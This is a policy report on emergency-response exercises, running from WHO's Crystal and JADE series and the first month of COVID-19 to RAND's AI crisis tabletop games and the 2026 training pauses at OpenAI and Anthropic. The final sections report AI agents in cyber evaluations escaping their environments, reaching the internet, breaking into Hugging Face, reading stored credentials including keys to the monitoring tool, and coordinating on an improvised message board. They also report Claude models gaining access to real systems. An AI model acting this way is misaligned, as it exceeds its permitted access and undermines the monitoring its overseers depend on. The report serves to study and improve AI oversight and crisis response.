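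In 2025, 195 states submitted their self-assessments and WHO supported 20 external evaluations, according to WHO's *Health Emergency Preparedness* (2026). At that rate, evaluating every state once would take about ten years. Governments can hold reviews early in a response, while it continues or after it ends. WHO's *Country Implementation Guidance* (2018) sets criteria for the exercises and reviews that count towards official monitoring of the IHR.

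In one document, WHO presents exercises as evidence that a system works, not just that it exists. The document lists WHO's main exercises of 2025, on a nuclear accident, vaccine manufacturing and pandemic finance, but does not give their results.

### Exercise Crystal in the Western Pacific

WHO's Western Pacific office has run Exercise Crystal almost every year since 2008. The office sends a fictional emergency to the national focal points, which WHO must be able to reach at any hour, and records what they do. The table shows seven of the sixteen exercises held up to 2024. The percentages are shares of the countries and areas that took part.

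| Year | Scenario | Took part | Reached by telephone | Notified WHO | Contacted another agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Unknown disease | 23 of 27 | 57% | No data | No data |
| 2011 | Severe respiratory illness | 18 of 27 | 50% | 28% | No data |
| 2016 | Novel coronavirus | 28 of 37 | 29% | 79% | 64% |
| 2017 | Influenza in cats and people | 30 of 37 | 87% | 87% | 80% |
| 2019 | Novel influenza | 14 of 37 | No data | 100% | No data |
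| 2023 | Radiological event | 33 of 37 | 61% | 91% | 52% |
| 2024 | Oropouche virus | 35 of 37 | 60% | 57% | 66% |

WHO reached nearly every participating office by email, but on average only 64% by telephone. The telephone figure was almost the same in 2024 as in 2008, so repeated practice doesn't seem to have fixed the problem. The measure was lenient, because WHO counted an office as reachable if it answered on an alternative number it had supplied. Email may be enough on a working day when everyone expects a message, but a telephone call is more likely to wake a duty officer at home.

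On average, 80% of participants notified WHO of the simulated event. The rate has not risen steadily, since the lowest figure came in 2011, the first year with data, and the second lowest in 2024. In the radiological exercise of 2023, most offices notified WHO, but only 42% supplied information for its bulletin to other governments. Health officials may have been less confident outside infectious disease.

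The last column of the table also needs careful reading. Participants could contact a "Simulator", a WHO employee who played the part of other ministries and agencies. An email to the Simulator showed that an office knew it should consult someone, but it did not show that a real agriculture ministry would have answered.

The 2016 exercise happened to simulate a novel coronavirus. Of the 28 participants, 22 notified WHO, 18 contacted another agency and eight could be reached by telephone. The 2019 exercise, the last before the pandemic, had the lowest turnout of the series, partly because at least five countries were dealing with real measles outbreaks. The published totals don't identify countries, so they cannot show how China's office performed in either year. The series continues, and WHO counted 31 countries and areas, including Indonesia, in the exercise of 3 December 2025.

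### JADE in Europe

WHO's European office copied the format in 2018 for a series called Joint Assessment and Detection of Events (JADE). Officials stay in their usual workplaces and respond to emailed injects for about five hours. Twenty-seven of the 29 states invited took part in the first exercise, about contaminated tomatoes, according to WHO/Europe's *Exercise JADE 2018* (2019). In November 2019 the office invited all 55 states in the region, and 46 took part in a scenario about a virus that spread from cats to people.

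Before both exercises, the organisers telephoned offices that had not replied to a first email. Both times they found that many registered addresses or numbers no longer worked, and that some numbers led to the switchboard of a large organisation. After the first exercise, they recommended that each office replace its officials' personal addresses with a shared one, so that messages would still arrive when someone left.

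WHO/Europe's *Exercise JADE 2019* (2020) reported that none of the returning participants had followed this advice a year later. After the second exercise, one office switched to a shared address and six corrected outdated details. A shared mailbox costs very little, so the delay probably had more to do with nobody being responsible for the recommendation than with money.

Participants did better at judging whether they had to report the event. The IHR require a state to notify WHO if the answer to at least two of four questions is yes: is the event serious, is it unusual, could it spread internationally, and might other countries restrict travel or trade because of it? In 2019 all 46 participants concluded that they had to notify WHO, as did 20 of the 21 that answered the question in 2018.

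The execution was weaker. In 2019, 29% of the notifications at first lacked the required risk assessment, and participants often sent notifications to the wrong address. The organisers then gave them the right address and asked for the missing assessments. This was good teaching, but the final results therefore overstate how well the offices would have done unaided.

Most participants were also unfamiliar with the article of the IHR that lets a government consult WHO confidentially before deciding whether to notify. Governments with uncertain laboratory results or worries about their exports have the most reason to use this option. Officials in the exercise tended to name a means of communication, such as email, instead of the legal procedure.

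The two JADE reports and the published Crystal figures record whether offices responded, but not how long they took. The IAEA's logs are much more useful for measuring response times. Participants in the 2019 JADE exercise asked for real telephone calls, more time and false news in future scenarios. The 2025 edition switched to a chemical event but kept the emailed injects and the five-hour length. WHO's South-East Asia office runs a similar exercise, SAPHIRE, which in 2025 lasted four hours and used a food safety scenario.

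### Exercises within one country

WHO also helps individual governments hold exercises, which can involve the people who would carry out a response. In August 2025 it supported one in Ukraine on outbreaks spread by contaminated water, in which more than 150 people from local and national bodies took part (WHO/Europe, 2025). Another Ukrainian exercise, a tabletop on a radiological accident, brought together twelve organisations. Participants worked through six injects of rising difficulty, from the first notification of the accident to the evacuation of residents, and had a full day to discuss the results.

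Such exercises can reveal gaps between a hospital, a laboratory and a regional government that an email to one office in the capital would miss. Improvement is harder to assess. WHO/Europe's *Updates February 2019-2020* credited exercises in Albania, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan with raising those countries' capacities. To confirm such a gain, a government would have to run a comparable exercise later and record the same measures both times.

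### Polaris I and II

The Polaris exercises began after COVID-19 and test coordination between countries on a larger scale. They use the Global Health Emergency Corps, a framework WHO launched in 2023 to connect national emergency staff and help countries share experts. More than 15 countries took part in the first exercise, in April 2025, according to WHO (2025). Slides from IANPHI (2025), the international association of national public health institutes, list 17 countries and more than 300 people.

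In the scenario, an Arctic expedition found a well-preserved mammoth in melting permafrost, and a virus then spread around the world. One set of model figures described an outbreak on a cruise ship, in which each case led to two more eight days later. Forty per cent of patients needed intensive care, and 80 of the 100 beds were already occupied. Starting from one case, and assuming that no patient leaves intensive care, the 20 free beds would fill in about 40 days. If control measures cut onward infections from 2 to 1.4 per case, the beds would fill in about 70 days. Participants could use such a model to see how much time a decision would gain.

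Polaris II simulated a new bacterium on 22 and 23 April 2026, with 26 countries and territories, 600 experts and about 25 partner organisations taking part. On the first day, countries activated their emergency centres and looked for staff shortages, according to *The Region of the Americas continues to strengthen its pandemic response capacity* (2026) from the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's regional office for the Americas. On the second day, they requested outside help and joined a conference of emergency leaders.

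Officials named some problems afterwards. A Paraguayan official wanted earlier warnings to the public and more consistent surveillance in local communities. Colombia's emergency coordinator pointed to information systems that could not easily exchange data. In WHO's *Countries showcase global health emergency response and coordination capacities* (2026), a Philippine official stressed how hard it is to find extra staff in a country of many islands.

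The organisers selected these comments for press releases, and they are not an evaluator's findings. EMPHNET's *Practicing today for tomorrow's emergencies* reproduces a statement in which WHO's Director-General said Polaris II had shown "what is possible when we act together". Neither Polaris exercise appears to have a public after-action report. WHO said in April that one on Polaris II would follow, and that countries' recommendations from the first exercise had shaped the second, so organisers have evidently collected lessons.

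The Polaris II scenario also seems to have left out the most contentious decisions. The fictional outbreak had already spread across 27 countries, and WHO had declared it an international emergency. Participants could practise finding nurses and sharing data, but no government had to decide whether to reveal an outbreak that might close its ports, and the Director-General did not have to overrule a divided committee.

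### The first month of COVID-19

WHO's member states asked for an independent account of the COVID-19 pandemic. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by former heads of government Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, published it in May 2021 as *COVID-19: Make It the Last Pandemic*. The dates below come from the public record that the panel and WHO assembled.

| Date | Event |
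|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Wuhan's health authority alerts local hospitals to pneumonia of unknown cause |
| 31 December | The authority publishes a notice, which WHO's China office finds online |
| 1 January 2020 | WHO asks China to verify the reports |
| 3 January | China gives WHO information on 44 cases |
| 5 January | WHO alerts all governments through its protected website and publishes its first bulletin |
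| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first known case outside China |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus spreads between people |
| 22 and 23 January | WHO's emergency committee meets and cannot agree |
| 30 January | The committee meets again, and WHO declares an international emergency |
| 11 March | WHO describes the outbreak as a pandemic |

WHO therefore learned of the outbreak from a public notice rather than a formal notification by China's focal point. China answered the verification request after two days, although the IHR call for at least an initial reply within 24 hours. Another two days passed before WHO alerted every government. These delays were short compared with the 25 days between that alert and the declaration.

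On 22 and 23 January the committee was split over whether there was enough evidence to declare an international emergency. The IHR had no intermediate level of alarm, so the committee could only recommend for or against declaring one. The Independent Panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by the first meeting. It also thought WHO could have warned governments sooner to assume, even without proof, that the virus spread between people.

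Declaring the emergency a week earlier might not have helped much, because many governments did little after the actual declaration. The panel considered February 2020 a lost month, in which too many countries waited to see how the outbreak would develop. Some East Asian countries acted quickly, and several of them had recent experience of SARS or MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases.

Some governments also went further than WHO advised. On 30 January WHO recommended no restrictions on travel or trade. The next day the United States announced that it would bar most foreign travellers who had recently been in China, and Italy suspended flights from there. Whether WHO's advice was right remains disputed. New Zealand closed its border in March and had very few deaths in the pandemic's first two years, though it is an island country far from its neighbours. An exercise that rewards participants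 simply for following WHO's recommendations could therefore teach the wrong lesson.

A separate committee, which also reported in May 2021, reviewed how the IHR had worked during the pandemic. It blamed governments' failure to apply the rules more than the rules themselves. Many focal points lacked the authority to get information from other ministries or to prompt a decision. The committee wanted states to give national bodies more power to carry out the IHR, and the 2024 amendments now require a National IHR Authority. The Independent Panel went further and wanted WHO to be able to publish information about an outbreak without the government's approval.

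### What the rehearsals had left out

The pre-pandemic exercises covered useful parts of this sequence. Officials practised answering WHO, assessing an unfamiliar disease and correcting a draft bulletin. In the 2019 JADE scenario, WHO convened an emergency committee and declared an international emergency six weeks into the outbreak, but the organisers had scripted that decision and the focal points only received the news.

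A country also loses nothing by reporting a fictional virus, just as it loses nothing by releasing imaginary oil, and no local official has to admit to a superior that an outbreak is out of control. In Wuhan, police reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, who had warned colleagues about the disease. The JADE injects went straight to the national office with the equivalent information, so the exercise could test what that office did with a warning but not whether local officials would have let the warning reach it.

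The organisers came close to testing the conflict over trade in 2018. In the tomato scenario, the ministry of tourism and economy wrote to the health ministry about the risks to its sectors, but the focal points' task was to search WHO's website for similar outbreaks. A few participants who finished early then had to brief their trade ministry on the rules for travel and trade restrictions. Most of those who answered described measures to contain the disease instead, and WHO/Europe reminded them that a state must justify any such restriction on public health grounds.

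A future exercise could make this conflict harder to avoid by having a minister ask the focal point to wait for one more laboratory test, or by giving a regional official a reason to withhold cases. This would show whether the focal point has the legal authority to report despite an objection.

The early COVID-19 record suggests that the first warning in a coordinated AI halt may come from an employee or a journalist rather than from the government responsible for the developer, though this is an inference from one outbreak. If it is right, organisers should sometimes begin an exercise with a leak and see how quickly the other parties ask for verification, and what they do when the answer is late or incomplete.

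### Whether preparedness scores predicted anything

COVID-19 also tested the scores that governments and researchers had used to describe readiness. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the best known of these, the Global Health Security Index, in October 2019. It ranked 195 countries on published evidence of their capacities, including whether they had exercised their response plans. The United States ranked first, with 83.5 points out of 100, and Britain second, but both then had high death rates from COVID-19.

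Haider and colleagues (2020) checked both this index and the scores from WHO's external evaluations in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health preparedness are not correlated with countries' COVID-19 detection response time and mortality outcome*. The two sets of scores agreed closely, but neither predicted well how soon a country found its first case or how many people had died by July 2020. The share of people aged 65 or over predicted deaths much better.

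Differences in testing and age biased this comparison against the scores. A country with good laboratories detects more of its COVID-19 deaths, so a high capacity score can go with a high reported death rate. Richer countries also tend to have both higher scores and older populations, and older people are more likely to die of COVID-19.

A larger study, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky and colleagues, 2022), corrected for some of these problems. It compared estimated infections and the risk of death per infection across 177 countries up to September 2021, and still found no meaningful association between preparedness scores and either measure. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. Trust may have made people more willing to follow health advice, but a comparison between countries cannot establish that it was the cause.

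Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) reached a result more favourable to the index in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality standardised for under-reporting and age structure*. They used estimates of excess deaths, meaning all deaths above the normal level, and adjusted them for the age of each population. Countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths, with the United States a conspicuous exception. Several of the researchers had worked on the index, and the figures for many poor countries come from statistical models. Excess deaths are still a better measure than reported deaths, on which the index performed worst.

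Defenders of the index also argue that it measures what a country has available, not whether its leaders will use it. This argument is fair when the index serves as a list of gaps to fix, but weaker when it serves as a national ranking, because readers will take first place to mean that a country will cope well. The Independent Panel likewise concluded that the existing measures had not captured political leadership and public trust.

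None of these studies isolates the effect of exercises. A researcher could compare the countries that took part in Crystal or JADE before 2020 with those that did not, but participation was voluntary, and governments with better-run health ministries were probably more likely to join. It would be more practical for WHO to check whether the individual focal points that performed well in exercises also answered verification requests faster in real outbreaks.

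## AI crisis simulations held so far

Exercises on AI crises are much newer than those on oil, nuclear accidents and disease, and most published results date from 2025 and 2026. They also differ in purpose, because officials have no standing AI halt regime to practise. Organisers have mainly used them to find out what officials would want to know and do in a crisis. Nearly all are short tabletop exercises, and only some raised the question of stopping anything.

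### RAND's simulated White House meetings

The largest series comes from RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments. Its "Day After AGI" exercises concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Participants play members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor.

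Each exercise takes two hours, and the 10 to 16 participants don't have to prepare. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They discuss what it means, consider options from their fictional staffs and recommend a course of action to the president. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again. Afterwards, RAND analysts review the notes to identify the judgements participants disagreed on and the capabilities and plans the group lacked.

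Girven, one of the researchers, counted 52 exercises on nine scenarios when the first results came out in October 2025. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number in the hundreds. The published reports cover far fewer, with 27 runs across four reports titled *Infinite Potential*. Their scenarios are a race to AGI (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a cyberattack by rogue AI agents (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a pandemic that began with an AI-designed virus (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), and domestic unrest over AI (RAND's report on "societal warfare").

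| Scenario | Report | Runs | Crisis | A judgement participants struggled with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | Predd and colleagues | 6 | China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within a year; an American company then claims to have reached it and asks for government support | Whether the first to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage |
| Robot Insurgency | Smith and colleagues | 4 | A cyberattack through vehicles, robots and utilities kills 26 people in Los Angeles; a week later, uncontrolled AI agents turn out to be responsible | Who carried out the attack |
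| Viral Uplift | Shenk and colleagues | 10 | An AI-generated virus escapes by accident, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons | Whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people misusing them |
| Societal Warfare | RAND | 7 | China exploits American grievances about AI, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure | How to tell protest from foreign interference in time to respond |

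### Shutting down machines without knowing how

The four Robot Insurgency runs, held over two months from the spring of 2025, are the most informative about a halt, because participants in every one wanted to shut something down. They wanted to switch off infected robots, drones and vehicles, and to disconnect vulnerable infrastructure before the agents reached it. These machines were already in use, and Smith and colleagues do not record anyone proposing to stop the training of new models.

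Participants first wanted to know who was responsible. They considered an attack by China an act of war, and in that case wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. Because the US government could hardly do both, participants looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

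They also asked whether more attacks were coming, whether the attack was deliberate or accidental, and what the AI agents were trying to achieve. The government would have had trouble answering because it has limited ability to observe an AI system's behaviour. It would have needed information from the companies that owned the affected networks and expertise from AI laboratories.

Participants could advise a fictional president to order a shutdown, but they doubted that the government could carry it out and had no clear picture of what would happen next. They did not know which machines were in use in the country, or how to turn off only the dangerous ones. The companies that made and operated the machines, including some outside the United States, would have had to cooperate. Smith and colleagues name no law or official that could have compelled a company to act. Some participants suggested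 building physical shutdown switches into the machines, since software switches might fail once an attacker was inside. Two groups also discussed what such switches would mean for security and civil rights.

In every run, some participants also wanted plans for continuing AI research and development during the attack, because they expected to need AI to defend against AI. This would be a serious problem for a halt, because the officials most alarmed by a rogue system might also be the ones asking laboratories for a better defensive model. A halt that didn't allow defensive work could lose their support. This is an inference, because nobody proposed a halt to the participants.

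All four groups wanted a back channel to China, set up in advance, for dealing with rogue AI agents. In one run, participants pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications by then, so the channel would need equipment that did not depend on those networks.

### When the choice was to race or to slow down

The Two Moonshots scenario came closer to a decision about training. A company that claimed to have reached AGI asked the government for help, and the government could have asked it to slow down. According to Predd and colleagues, participants often recommended measures to speed it up instead, including more investment, looser energy regulation and access to sensitive or even classified data.

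Participants' recommendations depended largely on whether they worried more about falling behind China or about safety. The first group wanted to speed up American work or obstruct Chinese work, while the second was willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. The same people might therefore have voted differently on a halt depending on how the organisers described the Chinese programme.

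Participants also had to judge whether the company had really reached AGI and whether China could do so in a year. Across the six runs, Girven repeatedly found a need for independent technical verification. Without it, a halt triggered by a dangerous capability would depend on the claims of a developer that might have commercial reasons to exaggerate or play down what it had built.

In the Viral Uplift runs, 119 participants faced a pandemic that AI had helped to cause. They debated whether restricting AI models would do more good than pursuing the groups that wanted biological weapons. Shenk and colleagues report that the participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This was sensible once the virus was spreading, since stopping an AI model would not have cured the people infected. It also suggests that a scenario set after the harm has occurred is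 a poor test of a halt meant to prevent it.

### Acting against a developer the state had backed

RAND Europe developed a different scenario with the British government's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers.

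In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly supported and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company would have meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a strategic asset. Ministers also had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves and relied on what the developer chose to tell them. Participants later suggested using public funding and procurement as leverage to obtain more information.

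Before they could decide anything, participants had to agree on whether this was a national crisis or a routine problem for the cybersecurity agencies. They had no agreed threshold, and spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. The IEA's old 7% trigger had faults, but it gave officials a specific number to discuss.

In the second turn, another developer released an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run on their own computers. It had the same capabilities and few safety restrictions. The government then lost the leverage it had held in the first turn, when it had only one company to pressure. A halt to training would come too late for a model already in circulation, though it might delay the next one.

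Shamir and colleagues found that participants wanted international arrangements that could start quickly, because negotiating during the crisis was too slow. Participants disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, even with possible adversaries. A coordinated halt would require the wider sharing, at least about the warning that triggered it.

### A suspected loss of control, and a workshop in Ottawa

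On 8 April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran a crisis exercise at a symposium in Washington. Participants played American agencies such as the CIA and the State Department, and some represented foreign governments, including China's. They first received ambiguous intelligence that a frontier AI laboratory might have lost control of a system, then signs of foreign interference, and then indications that China might have developed AGI.

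The design was promising for studying a halt because it included an uncertain trigger and a rival. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) mostly lists the questions teams discussed, such as how to verify the intelligence and contain the system. It omits the number of participants, what they decided, and whether anyone tried to stop the laboratory's work. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "nothing in place—no plan, no manual", and doubted that anyone could write a plan covering every contingency.

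Two weeks earlier, on 26 March 2025, the Canadian government helped to run a related event in Ottawa. Its Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, brought together about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. The participants spent a day on five possible futures for 2030, from a stall in AI progress to a superintelligence that nobody controls (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, *AI National Security Scenarios*).

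The recommendations raised there included preventing anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process had found the risk tolerable, and requiring prior authorisation for systems above certain capability thresholds. These measures are close to a halt, but they came from a discussion of policy over several years, in which nobody had to decide that afternoon, on incomplete evidence, whether to stop a particular training run.

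A multinational exercise with NATO teams simulated simultaneous cyber, physical and information attacks by adversaries using AI. A policy brief by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) quotes an observer who found that ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other". Participants joined from Poland or their home countries, and teams had difficulty coordinating across time zones. The exercise was not about stopping AI, but a halt could face the same difficulty. Washington and Beijing are twelve or thirteen hours apart, so one side would usually receive an urgent message about a halt outside office hours.

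Exercises have also informed scenarios and policy research. About 25 tabletop exercises informed AI 2027, a fictional account of rapid AI progress, though a reader cannot easily tell which of its events came from them. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) drew on five RAND exercises, interviews and earlier research to examine what companies and civil society could do. They want frontier developers to have formal routes for raising a risk with senior management. A halt would need such a route inside each company, because the first person to see a warning sign might be an engineer with no authority to stop a training run.

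### Why the exercises say little about speed

None of the detailed findings includes a decision time. Smith and colleagues record what each group wanted, but not whether it settled on a recommendation or how long that took. Their scenario also jumps forward by about a week between turns, whatever the group has decided.

The format would make any such figure hard to interpret. Even with no briefings, 13 people sharing the two hours equally would each have about nine minutes to speak. Because the facilitator has to move on, the group may appear to reach a decision that a real committee would postpone, or may have to cut short a discussion that a real committee would finish with another hour.

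The qualitative evidence suggests that decisions would be slow. In the Societal Warfare games, RAND found that players struggled to work out who was responsible and to choose a response quickly enough for it to be useful. Some Two Moonshots participants wanted to bypass the government's usual procedures, though mainly to respond more aggressively to the race. A government that set up a fast procedure for accelerating AI might also be able to use it for a halt, but a halt would probably need different legal powers.

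### Who took part and who wrote the story

The Robot Insurgency runs involved 50 people: 17 current or former US officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. Only the last run consisted entirely of officials, and the published breakdown does not separate current from former ones. A former deputy secretary knows how such meetings work but cannot show what the present administration would accept, and an analyst playing the defence secretary is even less able to do so.

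RAND invited officials whose work touched on AI or national security, and others who had shown an interest in AI or been recommended, so the participants may take AI risks more seriously than the average cabinet member. The European sessions had senior policymakers throughout, which makes their difficulty with the crisis threshold stronger evidence.

Organisers can also shape the result through the scenario. In the Robot Insurgency briefing, the US government was already considering shutting down digital systems to contain AI agents, so the fact that every group took up the idea is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers chose to emphasise loss of control. They also adjusted the scenario between the four runs to sharpen the discussion, so the runs are not strict repetitions. The work was paid for partly by gifts to RAND, including some from donors known for their concern about AI risk,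 such as Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. RAND states that donors had no influence on the findings.

Smith and colleagues say the series is meant to explore a poorly understood problem and find gaps, which small groups can do well. If three experienced officials independently ask who has the power to disconnect a data centre and nobody knows, the gap is probably real. But four meetings of small groups cannot show how likely a government would be to order a halt, even when a result appears in all four runs.

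### The parts of a halt nobody has rehearsed

Participants in these exercises mostly practised assessing a crisis and deciding what to recommend. The table shows how the seven steps of an emergency response would apply to a coordinated halt. Its last column lists functions for which the published accounts report no test.

| Step | What participants did | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Received a briefing that something had gone wrong | Whether a developer's staff would notice the warning sign unprompted |
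| Notify | Asked for channels to companies, allies and China | Whether a real message reaches someone in each company and capital who can act on it |
| Assess | Listed the evidence they lacked | Whether outside experts can examine a suspect model or training run quickly |
| Decide | Advised a fictional president or discussed options as ministers | Whether rival governments can agree on the same stop, with legal power to order it |
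| Implement | Discussed shutdowns and restrictions on access | Whether operators can stop a training run, and prevent it from restarting elsewhere |
| Verify | Asked for independent ways to check developers' claims | Whether inspectors can confirm that every covered run in every country has stopped |
| Stand down | Discussed longer-term reforms | Who may restart training, in what order and on what evidence |

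Companies may have gone further in private. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* relays an Axios report that Anthropic, OpenAI and others are working through scenarios in which a rogue AI damages banks, telecommunications or power supplies. OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold preparedness exercises, but the companies have not released results. The planning also covers how to brief Congress after a major incident. The planners reportedly expect that Congress might then try to slow or shut down AI development, but would struggle to do so.

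## The training pauses of 2026 at OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each suspended some of their training and testing after AI agents gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. These pauses are the closest thing to real evidence on stopping frontier training, although each company acted alone and without a government order.

Most of the training they interrupted was reinforcement learning (RL), a stage in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good results. They also suspended some evaluations, which test what a model can do, and OpenAI suspended some inference, which means running an existing model. The table combines the companies' accounts with news reports, and times are in UTC.

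| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI staff investigate a security alert about agents in a cyber evaluation and let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | They find that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data |
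| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI at 12:03, and staff begin stopping the evaluation at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in, and discloses this the next day |
| 23 July | OpenAI staff report that they have shut down the main family of models involved; Anthropic halts some cyber evaluations |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more model from that family |
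| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents involving its own models |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some RL, and says its largest planned run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 31 August | Anthropic says it paused some RL for several weeks and has resumed most of it |
| 20 September | OpenAI begins a wider pause after a research model reaches the internet |
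| 1 October | OpenAI resumes RL and internal inference, and announces this on 23 October |

### The warnings before the July attack

According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the discovery that its agents were probably responsible came nine days after the first break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data.

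OpenAI had also seen signs of trouble well before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 26 May, around the time agents first got onto the internet without permission, an internal team noticed the unauthorised access and saw an agent using an improvised message board. A month later, a monitoring tool picked up suspicious activity and staff traced it to the right evaluation, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After the more serious discovery of 5 July, OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the evaluations within two days, and agents got back onto the internet almost at once. The managers responsible for incidents still did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

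Detection therefore worked on 27 June, but judgement failed. A rule about when to stop might have helped, and OpenAI has since adopted one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the rule, under which staff are expected to pause an activity if they receive an alert of the highest priority and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. Someone must now justify continuing the activity, rather than stopping it as before.

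### How long it took to shut down one model

On 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the evaluation. In that time, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys from OpenAI's own systems, including some for the monitoring tool that had sent the alert. OpenAI had completely blocked new runs of the evaluation by the next day.

Shutting down the model took longer. Staff reported that all work with its model family had been shut down by 23 July. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the model and to others derived from it. These dates are hard to reconcile unless the second step mainly concerned the derived models. On 29 July the company shut down another saved version that it had missed and that was receiving little traffic.

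OpenAI needed ten days to shut down the last known copy, even with full access to its own computers and a strong incentive to find it. If it had declared on 23 July that the models were off, the statement would have been honest but incorrect. Inspectors in a coordinated halt would have less access than OpenAI's staff had, and someone might be hiding a copy from them. They would probably need more than ten days, though this is inferred from a single case.

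### What OpenAI paused in August

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI suspended inference in its research clusters for frontier-model runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which work could resume. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI has not given the pause's start or end date, but it had apparently ended when the company announced it.

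Besides the attack, OpenAI was responding to early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. Its safety rules required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official said the company had told the administration voluntarily.

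The hold on the largest run is harder to interpret because outsiders cannot tell whether engineers interrupted a run in progress or postponed one that had not begun. In August OpenAI called the run "planned", but its *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company had "restarted" it. A coordinated halt would require interrupting runs, so this case may be less informative about halting than it seems.

OpenAI restarted the run after putting new safety and security requirements in place. During the pause, it did smaller-scale training to test its safeguards and gather evidence about how the models behaved. Neither post gives a measurable threshold the company had to meet, and neither mentions a pause in pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

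Unlike participants in an exercise, the company made a real sacrifice. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving a figure, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitored. It also paused while a competitor did not, at least publicly. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the two companies might end up on different release schedules as both prepared to go public.

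### The wider pause of September

In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access during training. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In July, the alert came eight days after the first break-in at Hugging Face.

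This time OpenAI halted both training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the triggering incident to 2 September, but this is probably a typo for 20 September.

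Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and some routes to the internet. OpenAI fixed these and barred internet access for frontier training. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the resulting offline environments. This test was a more concrete condition for restarting than the one in August, but OpenAI designed it, ran it and decided that it had passed.

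OpenAI also replayed recordings of the July incident through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but it probably overstates how well the system would detect a new incident, since the engineers who expanded it already knew what had happened in July.

Outsiders learned of the restart 22 days after it happened. The delay mattered little for a voluntary pause, but if a rival government had stopped its own developers in return, it would have held them back for three weeks after the company resumed training.

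### Anthropic's narrower pauses

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine its own evaluations, where it found three cases of Claude models gaining access to real computer systems. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, reportedly from 23 July, and briefly halted its internal ones. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company paused "higher-risk" RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a set of tasks and the software that scores the model's attempts. The post gives no dates for either pause.

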